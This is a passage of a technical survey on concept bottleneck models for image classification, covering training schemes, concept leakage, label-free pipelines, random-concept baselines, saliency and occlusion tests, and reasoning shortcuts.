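In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the encoder's output and can compensate for its systematic errors. Suppose the encoder in the worked example gives uncertain narrowing scores of 0.6 to every narrowed knee and 0.4 to every other knee. An independent predictor, with the weight of 1.2 that it learned from true labels, would separate the two groups by only 0.24 grade points. A sequential predictor can learn a weight of 6 and lower its constant by 2.4. Narrowed knees then correctly get 6 × 0.6 − 2.4 = 1.2 extra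 points, and the others get 6 × 0.4 − 2.4 = 0. But this predictor is fitted to scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If a radiologist overwrites a narrowed knee's score with 1, narrowing adds 3.6 points instead of 1.2, so correcting the concept score can make the predicted grade less accurate.

### What joint training may change

Joint training also lets errors in the answer reshape the concept scores. Add a second X-ray, B, to the example. Both knees have a spur and a narrowed joint but no sclerosis, so their concept labels are identical. The spur in B is much larger, and radiologists graded A as 2 and B as 3. An encoder trained only on the concepts has no reason to score the two differently. Under joint training it does, because the size of the spur is visible in the X-ray and helps to predict the grade. With the weights of the label predictor unchanged, the scores might move like this:

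| X-ray | Encoder trained on | Spur | Narrowing | Sclerosis | Answer | True grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | concepts only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 2 |
| B | concepts only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 3 |
| A | concepts and grade | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.01 | 2 |
| B | concepts and grade | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.39 | 3 |

Both answers improve, and all the scores still round to the correct label, so concept accuracy stays at 100%. But a large spur has raised B's sclerosis score, which is a case of leakage.

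The weight λ determines whether training makes this change. The change lowers the total squared error in the two grades from 0.67 to 0.38 but raises the cross-entropy of the six concept scores from 0.87 to 1.61. With λ = 1, the joint loss would rise from 1.54 to 1.99. With λ = 0.01, it would fall from 0.68 to 0.39. The change lowers the joint loss only when λ is below about 0.39.

The joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. This was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, but the two values are not directly comparable because *L*_C adds up 112 losses for the birds and ten for the knees. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept scores matched the true concepts less well, and replacing those scores with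 the true values made the grades slightly worse.

### Logits, probabilities or yes and no

A builder also has to choose the form in which the label predictor receives the concepts. Logits preserve the finest distinctions. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor logits in their sequential and joint bird models. The version with probabilities made more errors in classifying species, and they suspect that the sigmoid makes the network harder to train because it maps large scores to nearly the same value.

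Rounding concept scores to present or absent discards the most information. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that models with hard concepts can have a higher task error than models with soft ones before any intervention. In the engine example, four yes-or-no concepts allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a model with four hard concepts could give at most 16 different estimates of an engine's remaining life. Forest and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to predict a continuous quantity from yes-or-no concepts. A model with soft concepts can give finer estimates only by using differences between scores that are not in the labels.

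The schemes described so far score each concept separately, so a model can label a tail both black and white. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead treat the bird attributes in each group as mutually exclusive and make their probabilities add up to one. This suits tail shape better than colour, because a bird can have several colours at once. Partly for this reason, many workers in the study by Collins and colleagues gave the attributes in a group a total of more than 100%.

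### Accuracy in 2020 and since

The table shows the errors that Koh and colleagues reported in 2020. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, measured in grade points for the grade and on a standardised scale for the concepts. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
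| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

On the knee data, the sequential and joint models performed better than the standard network, and the independent model performed about as well as it, given the variation between training runs. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, all three models did worse than the standard network. Species error was more than four percentage points lower with joint training than with sequential training, while concept error was nearly the same. The worked example shows one way this can happen, but joint training may also have found better visual features.

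Training on the concept labels did not itself reduce accuracy. A network that predicted concepts and species side by side, without a bottleneck, had a species error of 16.2%, lower than that of the standard network. The loss of accuracy on the birds comes from predicting species from the 112 scores alone.

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the good results on the knees. They analysed an idealised case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of *d* input features, and the answer is a noisy linear function of *k* concepts. They compared how far an independent CBM and a standard model fall short of the best possible predictor, given a large amount of training data. The ratio of the two shortfalls is at most

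((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. A short list of cleanly labelled concepts can therefore make learning much more efficient, but the analysis assumes that the list is complete.

Bottlenecks also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network then misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the CBMs. Many species share each concept, so concepts were less tied to any one background. Koh and colleagues caution that CBMs might not have this advantage with a different set of concepts or another kind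 of change.

Later results for plain CBMs are similar to the early ones. Park and colleagues reported 74.3% accuracy on the birds in 2025, close to the 76% of the independent and sequential models of 2020, and their modified training method reached 79.0%. Forest and colleagues found in 2024 that concept-based models could match or beat standard networks on the simulated engines. Saralajew and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from differences in accuracy on the birds, because the labels are imprecise and a higher score may come from better recognition of the species as a whole.

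In their 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues still describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They attribute it to concept lists that omit information the task needs. A longer list or a more complex label predictor can recover the accuracy, but makes the model harder to understand. Kalampalikis and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of standard networks even when concepts are missing, using a side channel that carries the information the concepts leave out.

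## Building the model without human concept labels

Labelling a million photographs for a thousand concepts would take a billion labels, so the early CBMs used small datasets such as the bird dataset. In 2022, researchers began using large pretrained models instead of human labellers. In the usual pipeline, a language model writes the list of concepts, a vision-language model scores each concept on each image, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores.

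In their May 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues distinguish a concept's semantics (what it means to people) from its grounding (how a model detects it in data). A radiologist who marks a bone spur on an X-ray supplies both. In the automated pipeline, the semantics comes from a phrase such as "a red head" and the grounding from a vision-language model's score for that phrase. A builder who never compares these scores with human labels does not know whether the grounding matches the semantics.

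### Label-free CBM

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues described a way to turn an existing image network into a CBM. They used it to build what they believe was the first CBM for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

They first used three prompts per class to ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases that did not fit any training images well. This left 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4,505 for ImageNet. For the 200 bird species, they used only the first prompt and kept 211 concepts.

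A table of scores from the vision-language model CLIP then replaced the table of human labels. CLIP has an image encoder *E*_I and a text encoder *E*_T, which turn images and phrases into vectors of the same length. The score *P*_ij = *E*_I(*x*_i)·*E*_T(*t*_j) is high when phrase *t*_j fits image *x*_i well. The table has a row for each image and a column for each phrase.

The existing network, called the backbone, turns each image into a vector of features *z*. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted a matrix *W*_c so that each concept score in *W*_c*z* rises and falls with CLIP's score for that concept's phrase across the training images. They standardised and cubed both sets of scores before comparing them, which gives most weight to the images that fit the phrase best. They dropped any concept whose scores on validation images had a similarity to CLIP's below 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match.

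Finally, they trained a linear label predictor with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the answer, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supported it.

The ImageNet model was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the birds the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%, but the bird backbone had already been trained to recognise the species. Accuracy hardly depended on the filters. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.6% without any of them and 86.3% with them. Oikarinen and colleagues present this as robustness to small changes in the concept list, but it could also indicate that the model makes little use of the concepts' meanings.

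They acknowledge that GPT-3 may omit important concepts, and that two species of snake may differ in patterns that are hard to put into words. The method also works best on images that CLIP handles well, so they recommend human labels for medical datasets that have them. For chest X-rays without concept labels, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapted the method, using GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It then split each concept's scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent". This always marks some images as "present", even if none shows the concept.

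### Post-hoc CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM

Post-hoc CBM, introduced by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou in 2022, also leaves the backbone unchanged. It represents each concept as a direction in the backbone's activations. The direction can be a CAV, which requires labelled example pictures, often from another dataset. If the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, the direction can instead be CLIP's vector for the concept's name. Oikarinen and colleagues cite an accuracy of 59.6% for Post-hoc CBM on the birds, well below their own model's, even though Post-hoc CBM used the human-written attributes. One variant of Post-hoc CBM adds a side channel to recover accuracy.

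LaBo ("Language in a Bottle") is a 2023 design by Yang and colleagues. A language model writes a large pool of candidate concepts, and an optimisation step selects some of them. CLIP then scores how well an image matches each selected concept, and these scores go straight into the linear layer. CLIP therefore has to run on every new image, whereas Label-free CBM uses it only during training.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's score for the whole image with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of the image. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence in at least one box exceeds a threshold, and a concept that never gets a box is dropped. This is meant to remove concepts that can't be seen in a photograph, such as "loud music", a concept in Label-free CBM. Srivastava and colleagues also trained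 the encoder on the contents of single boxes, so that it learned concepts without their surroundings.

However, they ran the detector only on the phrases listed for the image's true class. If the list for a species does not include "red head", every photograph of that species gets the label "absent", even if the head is visibly red. The labels therefore contain information about the class before training begins, much like the majority-vote labels for the birds.

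| Design | Source of the concept list | Replacement for human labels on the task's images |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Language model | CLIP's score for the whole image |
| Post-hoc CBM | Existing dataset or knowledge graph | Labelled pictures from elsewhere, or CLIP's vector for the name |
| LaBo | Language model, followed by selection | CLIP's score for the whole image |
| VLG-CBM | Language model | Boxes from an object detector |

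### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A builder can also find features in a network's activations first and name them afterward. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, using only a few of them for any one input. Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) applies this to CLIP's activations and gives each feature the name whose CLIP vector is most similar to it. The drawback is that the builder can't specify the list of concepts in advance. A radiologist who wants a score for bone spurs gets one only if the autoencoder happens to find such a feature.

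Sparse autoencoders often produce thousands of features, far more than a person can check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, published a method in October 2026 for selecting a small set. They first train an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on the backbone's output. They then build up a CBM by adding one feature at a time. In each round, they take the images where the CBM differs most from the teacher and find the parts that the teacher relies on and the CBM does not. Features active in those parts become candidates. Each candidate gets the score

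*s*_j = ‖*c*_jᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*_j‖,

where *c*_j holds the feature's activations on all the images and *R* is the part of the teacher's output that the features chosen so far cannot predict linearly. The candidate with the highest score joins the CBM. In one run, a feature that responds to toothed chains improved the recognition of chainsaws.

In five of six image tasks, the method used 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier on the whole set. In the sixth, which used images of skin lesions, the CBM still needed about half of the active features. Its accuracy was at most two percentage points below the teacher's on all six tasks. The order of selection also lets the CBM use fewer features on easy images. It identified a gorilla with over 90% confidence from two features, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

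A short list of features makes more careful naming practical. Stammer and colleagues used an automated system that can generate or edit pictures to test, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. They still recommend that a person check the system's names, and acknowledge that nobody has verified how reliable they are. They also point out that the method selects features for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a spurious cue, the CBM will probably rely on it too.

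### Random words as concepts

If a CBM depends on the meaning of its concepts, replacing them with nonsense should make it much less accurate. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, using CBMs with a linear concept encoder on top of the backbone. They replaced the written concepts with random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan", or with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The models still classified at least 85% of images correctly.

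They call the cause the "linearity problem". The encoder multiplies the backbone's features by one matrix and the label predictor multiplies the result by another, so *W*_F(*W*_c*z*) equals (*W*_F*W*_c)*z*, a single linear classifier on the features. Suppose a backbone computes two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and only *z*₁ matters for the class. Someone adds two meaningless concepts, "jurisprudence" = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ and "fifth" = *z*₁ − *z*₂. The label predictor can add the two scores, divide by three and recover *z*₁ exactly.

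With more concepts, there is more room for this kind of recovery. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound for *k* concepts that are random linear mixtures of *d* features. Take any linear classifier on the features, with weights *w*. The average squared error of the best imitation built from the random concepts is at most

λ_max(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*,

where λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. Label-free CBM's backbone for ImageNet computes 2,048 features, and its concept layer has 4,505 scores. That many random mixtures would preserve everything in the features, although a label predictor limited to about 30 concepts per class could not use all of it.

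*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) argues that fewer random concepts may be enough in practice, because a network's activations usually vary in far fewer than *d* independent ways. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random directions. The accuracy of the CBMs with named concepts is therefore not evidence that those concepts are meaningful, though they may be.

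Tapli and colleagues address this by making the encoder non-linear. They put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two of the encoder's linear layers, so the matrices can no longer be combined into one. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 percentage points, though it remained far above the 1% expected from guessing.

The change also lowered the model's accuracy with sensible concepts to 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to the backbone's features. Training the label predictor to imitate that classifier raised accuracy to 85.5%, but Tapli and colleagues caution that this may reintroduce leakage.

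### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues kept the linear layers and limited how many concepts each class could use. They measured this by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor. The table shows accuracy with this number set to five. The first four columns use CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, and the last uses a network already trained on the bird species.

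| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds, CLIP backbone | Birds, bird-trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's encoder, the limit of five concepts per class works as intended, and random concepts do worse than all three designs. With the bird-trained backbone, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and trail VLG-CBM by only seven. That backbone's features already separate the species, so a few arbitrary mixtures of those features are probably enough to tell most species apart. A builder who uses a backbone trained on the task therefore needs the comparison with random concepts even under this limit.

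The limit also makes explanations more accurate. Builders often explain a prediction by listing the five concepts that contributed most, even if the model used many more. To test this practice on the birds, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, because they had trained it with the limit.

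### Testing the scores against known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether a CBM's concept scores respond to the concepts they are named after, such as whether its "striped" score responds to stripes. Comparisons with random concepts can't show this, because they only test whether the model's accuracy depends on its concept list. The test used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, colour and texture were known. The images were divided into 36 classes. The researchers measured how often each CBM's concept scores were correct, then replaced its trained label predictor with a fixed rule that converts true concepts into the correct class. If the concept scores are right, the fixed rule should work as well as the trained predictor.

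| Labels used to train the concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (Label-free CBM) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| Labelled pictures of a different kind (Post-hoc CBM) | 77% | 100% | 21% |

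The trained predictors were almost perfect in every case, even when the concept scores were wrong nearly half the time. VLG-CBM had fairly high concept accuracy, but its result under the fixed rule was close to guessing (2.8%). One likely reason is that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. Most concepts are absent from any single object, so these misses barely lower concept accuracy, but they remove the information that distinguishes the classes.

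Random errors did little harm because they averaged out in training. According to an analysis by Schmalwasser and colleagues, training on machine-made labels gives the right concept if the product of the label errors and each backbone feature averages zero. Errors unrelated to the features meet this condition. But if a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, its errors are correlated with the features for water, and training makes the "boat" score respond to water.

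Random errors did far more harm to Park and colleagues' bird models, but the two results are probably compatible. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained only a simple layer on top of a fixed backbone, using easy synthetic images, which leaves little room to memorise wrong labels.

The synthetic test may also exaggerate how bad the machine-made labels are. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to the difference between the test's coloured shapes on a white background and the natural photographs the model was trained on. They propose ranking labelling models by the correlation between label errors and features. That correlation alone is a poor guide, because it ranked Grounding DINO best of the three even though its concepts did worst under the fixed rule.

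They had more success predicting when Post-hoc CBM's borrowed example pictures would fail. They trained a classifier to distinguish the borrowed pictures from the task's own images. The more easily it told them apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 across pairs drawn from four sets of synthetic pictures. A builder can run this check without concept labels for the task.

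### Machine labels and human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-made labels with reference labels on three datasets, using the same concept list for every method. It reported precision, the share of machine labels that match the reference, and recall, the share of reference labels that the machine reproduces. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the best labelling model was LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, CLIP had a precision of only 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, and LLaVA scored 0.13 on both.

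On the birds, Grounding DINO reached 0.97 and 0.90. This is surprisingly good, since even people's labels for individual photographs often disagree with the majority-vote labels used as the reference. One possible explanation is that VLG-CBM runs the detector only on concepts listed for the true class, which rules out most false detections.

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine-made labels and measured how well the concept scores separated images with a concept from those without it. The table shows the AUC averaged over the concepts.

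| Model | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human or true labels | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Many of these values are below 0.5, which is odd because even guessing should give about 0.5, so the gaps between the models are more informative than the values themselves. Poor concepts often had little effect on the answers. All the face models predicted the celebrity's gender with an F1 score of at least 0.95. On the birds, Label-free CBM predicted the species with an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the CBM with human labels.

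Localised detection made the bird concepts much better, but VLG-CBM had the worst concepts of all on the faces. The benefit depends on how well the detector handles the images and phrases, and the quality of VLG-CBM's bird labels may be partly due to the true class. Debole and colleagues expect that larger vision-language models might label more accurately but would need more computation.

They also suggest asking people to label the concepts that the machine labels badly. This would take far less work than labelling everything, but they did not test it. The results for CBMs with human labels show how much the concepts could improve if people labelled all of them, but not how much a few labels would help. A builder would also need some human labels to find the badly labelled concepts, because the accuracy of the final answers does not reveal them.

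## Checking that each concept is the intended one

Comparing concept scores with human labels can reveal that a score is often wrong, but not that it is right for the wrong reason. If almost every arthritic knee in a dataset has both bone spurs and a narrowed joint, a "bone spur" score that responds to the narrowing will agree with the labels nearly as often as one that responds to the spur. Testing on held-out X-rays does not help, because they come from the same dataset and the two features occur together in them too.

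In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case with playing cards. Each picture shows three cards, each concept is one card, and the model classifies the hand by the rules of three-card poker. One version of the dataset has only six different hands, made from 11 cards. The two and the four of hearts occur only in the straight flush, so neither appears without the other. CBMs trained on these pictures got 99.99% of the concepts right. But an encoder could reach that accuracy by finding the two of hearts and reporting both cards, or by recognising the whole hand and listing its cards.

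Concepts need not always occur together for one to stand in for another. Raman and colleagues derived a bound on how well a model can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose the model has *s* clues, such as "black head" or "black back", and each of them gives the right value for "black tail" with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose also that each clue is present in at least a share β of the photographs. Then some predictor that never looks at the tail has an error of at most

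α + (1 − β)^*s*.

The first term bounds the error from misleading clues, and the second bounds the error from photographs with no clues. With five clues, each present in half of the photographs and right 98% of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The second term is valid only if the clues appear independently of one another. Five clues that always appear together help no more than one, so the bound is too low for birds that are black all over.

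### Where the model looks

A saliency map is the most direct way to ask which pixels a concept score depends on. One common method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image *x*′, such as random noise, and blends it gradually into the photograph *x*. The attribution of pixel *i* for concept *j* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*g*ⱼ(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*,

which adds up how strongly the score responds to that pixel along the way. The attributions of all pixels sum to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

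Margeloiu and colleagues used this method and two others to make the bird maps that missed the leg. They presented only example photographs from the training set and did not measure how much of each map fell on the right part, so it is hard to say how general the failure was.

Furby and colleagues suspected that the bird data were to blame, since all birds of a species share the same labels and some labels describe parts that the photograph hides. They tested this on playing cards, where every labelled card is visible. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels as relevance. They measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card that the concept names. If relevance did not depend on which card the concept names, about a third would fall on each.

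| Training pictures | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the named card |
|---|---|---|
| Cards drawn at random from all 52 | 99.93% | 70–80% for most concepts |
| All 52 cards, each type of hand equally common | 99.91% | 70–80% for most concepts |
| Six fixed hands | 99.99% | low for most concepts |
| Each type of hand equally common, but no concept labels in training | 50.25% | about 30–40% |

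The models with the highest concept accuracy had some of the worst maps. Among the fixed hands, the maps did highlight the right card for the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appears in two hands with different cards. The five of clubs also had a high share, but the maps for two other cards in the same hand highlighted it too, so the network was probably using it to recognise the hand. A map that highlights the right card is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the maps for the other concepts.

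These results show that a standard CBM can learn to use the right part of the image for each concept if the labels describe what is visible and the concepts occur in varied combinations. The evidence from real images is less clear. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on chest X-rays with 13 concepts, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the relevance maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Even for the best concepts, the average share of positive relevance inside the outline was just under 40%. That may still be well above chance where the outline is small.

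Furby and colleagues also trained models on subsets of the X-rays with fewer combinations of concepts, where all the images of a class had the same concept labels. These models highlighted similar areas whatever the concept. The models trained on the full data placed more relevance inside the outline for concepts such as collapsed lung tissue, but the models trained on the subsets did better for "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a model which uses the same area for every concept will do well on any concept found in that area. The subsets were also smaller, with between 636 and 44,974 images compared with 223,414 in the full training set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer combinations from the effect of less data.

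Saliency maps have limits that better data cannot remove. Each map explains one prediction on one image, and different methods can produce different maps. A map also shows which part of the image the model uses, but not which property of that part. For example, a "tail colour" score that depends entirely on the tail might be based on its shape.

### Altering what should not matter

Changing the image and measuring how the score changes does not require trusting a saliency method. Raman and colleagues did this in several ways, starting with simple pictures that have a triangle or a square in each position. The shapes vary independently, so the shape on the left does not help a network identify the one on the right. All the networks in the first set of experiments identified every shape correctly.

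The harshest test leaves the named shape untouched and searches for the change elsewhere in the picture that most alters the shape's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by at least 0.4 on average. For networks with seven layers, the change was more than 0.9, enough to turn a confident prediction of "square" into a confident prediction of "triangle". Deeper convolutional networks did worse than shallower ones even with the same number of parameters. Penalising large weights and training on altered pictures did not bring the change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

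This test may be too harsh. Image networks are generally vulnerable to changes found by a computer search, and the altered pictures may be unlike any the model would meet in use. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by penalising changes that strayed far from the original picture, and they still found slightly altered pictures that moved the score by nearly 1. The result shows that a score can remain open to outside influence even when the model is perfectly accurate on independent concepts, but not how often this happens with ordinary images.

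A milder test is to cover part of the image with a black patch. A concept's score should change when the patch covers the part that the concept describes, but not when it covers a part that belongs to another concept. The table shows the average change in score. COCO is a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a number, and ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution over vectors.

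| Images | Model | Concept's own part covered | Another concept's part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Birds | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
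| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The CBM does what it should on the shapes, although the same kind of network completely failed the computer-searched test, with a score change of 1.0. On the birds, which part the patch covers makes little difference. Black patches are unnatural too, but patches filled with average colours gave similar results.

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as better at respecting locality, partly because the changes found by search moved their scores less (by 0.72 and 0.64 on the shapes). The patch results do not support this recommendation well. On the shapes, covering the wrong part changed both designs' scores about as much as covering the right one, and far more than it changed the CBM's. On the birds, their scores barely moved, even when the patch covered the part they were supposed to describe.

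Raman and colleagues tested whether the bird models use the tail to predict its colour and shape. They covered the tail with patches of increasing size, up to a radius of 30% of the image's width. Even large patches changed the models' confident predictions little, so the models must have been inferring the tail's colour and shape from other parts of the bird, such as the chest. The training data encourage this, because photographs are labelled with a tail colour even when the tail is out of view.

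Another of their tests uses only real images. It measures how far apart the model's scores for a concept can be on two images with the same label for that concept. The gap shrank as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and COCO. This agrees with the playing card results, but removing combinations also removed training images, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. A gap can also be appropriate, because a model should give a lower score to a tail that is barely visible.

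Tests that never alter the image can miss these failures. Raman and colleagues scored how well one concept's prediction reveals other concepts. The score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for networks of every depth, which would suggest that the concepts were cleanly separated, but the image changes found by search affected shallow and deep networks very differently.

### Changing the background

In the TravelingBirds experiment, Koh and colleagues reshuffled the backgrounds behind the birds, and the joint CBM made fewer species errors than the standard network. A network that had learned nothing about backgrounds would have been unaffected, so both had relied on them to some extent, though the CBM did so less. Many species share each concept, so "black wing" appeared with many backgrounds.

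However, the result concerns species errors, and the birds were intact. If the encoder computes its "tail colour" score from the head, changing the background would not reveal this. Detecting it would require changing one part of the bird and leaving the rest alone, for example by repainting the tail. The CBM also misidentified nearly half of the birds, compared with about 20% on ordinary photographs, although pasted images may be harder for other reasons.

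### When wrong meanings give right answers

In the cases so far, concept labels defined what each score should mean, and the concern was whether the encoder used the right evidence. When concept labels are scarce or carry little weight in training, the model learns these meanings mostly from the task, which may not determine them. The model can then learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields correct final answers.

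The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the label is 1 only when exactly one of two concepts is present. An encoder that always gets both concepts wrong still leads to the correct label every time.

| True concepts | True label | Reported concepts | Label from the reported concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

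To state this generally, let *f* be the rule that turns concepts into labels, and let α now stand for the encoder's assignment of meanings, so that it reports α(*c*) when the true concepts are *c*. The task cannot reveal an error as long as

*f*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every combination *c* in the data.

The intended solution is α(*c*) = *c*, and every other solution is a shortcut. For XOR, α can map each of the four combinations to either of the two combinations with the same label. That makes 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts.

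For example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that classifies red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights will always stop when it should. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may pass a red light when the road is clear, the ambulance will wait at red lights and drive on when there is a pedestrian.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyses shortcuts in systems where people supply the rule *f* and the network learns only the concepts. It traces shortcuts to the rule, the combinations that occur in the data, the training objective and the encoder's architecture. Each offers a way to reduce the number of shortcuts. For instance, a second task that uses the same concepts adds another condition that α has to meet. In the driving example, the ambulance's own task would rule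 out the swap.

A CBM usually has to learn *f* as well, which gives it more freedom. For example, it can flip just one of the XOR concepts and learn "the two are equal" instead of "the two differ". If *f* can be any rule, an assignment is undetectable as long as combinations with different labels get different descriptions. This makes 84 of the 256 possible assignments for two concepts undetectable, compared with 16 when *f* is fixed. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They derived conditions under which the data determine both the concepts and the label predictor, and found that existing methods often failed to meet them in practice, even with several remedies combined. Debole and colleagues likewise conclude that CBMs without human concept labels can learn concepts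 far from the intended ones if only the task labels guide learning.

Concept labels remove the ambiguity when they cover the combinations that share a task label. The number of labels needed depends on the encoder. In the XOR task with a fixed rule and an encoder that can assign any meaning to any combination, one labelled image of "0, 0" fixes the encoder's output for that combination only, which cuts the 16 solutions to eight. Leaving only the intended solution requires one labelled image of each of the four combinations. With *k* concepts there can be 2^*k* combinations (1,024 for ten concepts), so labelling all of them soon becomes impractical.

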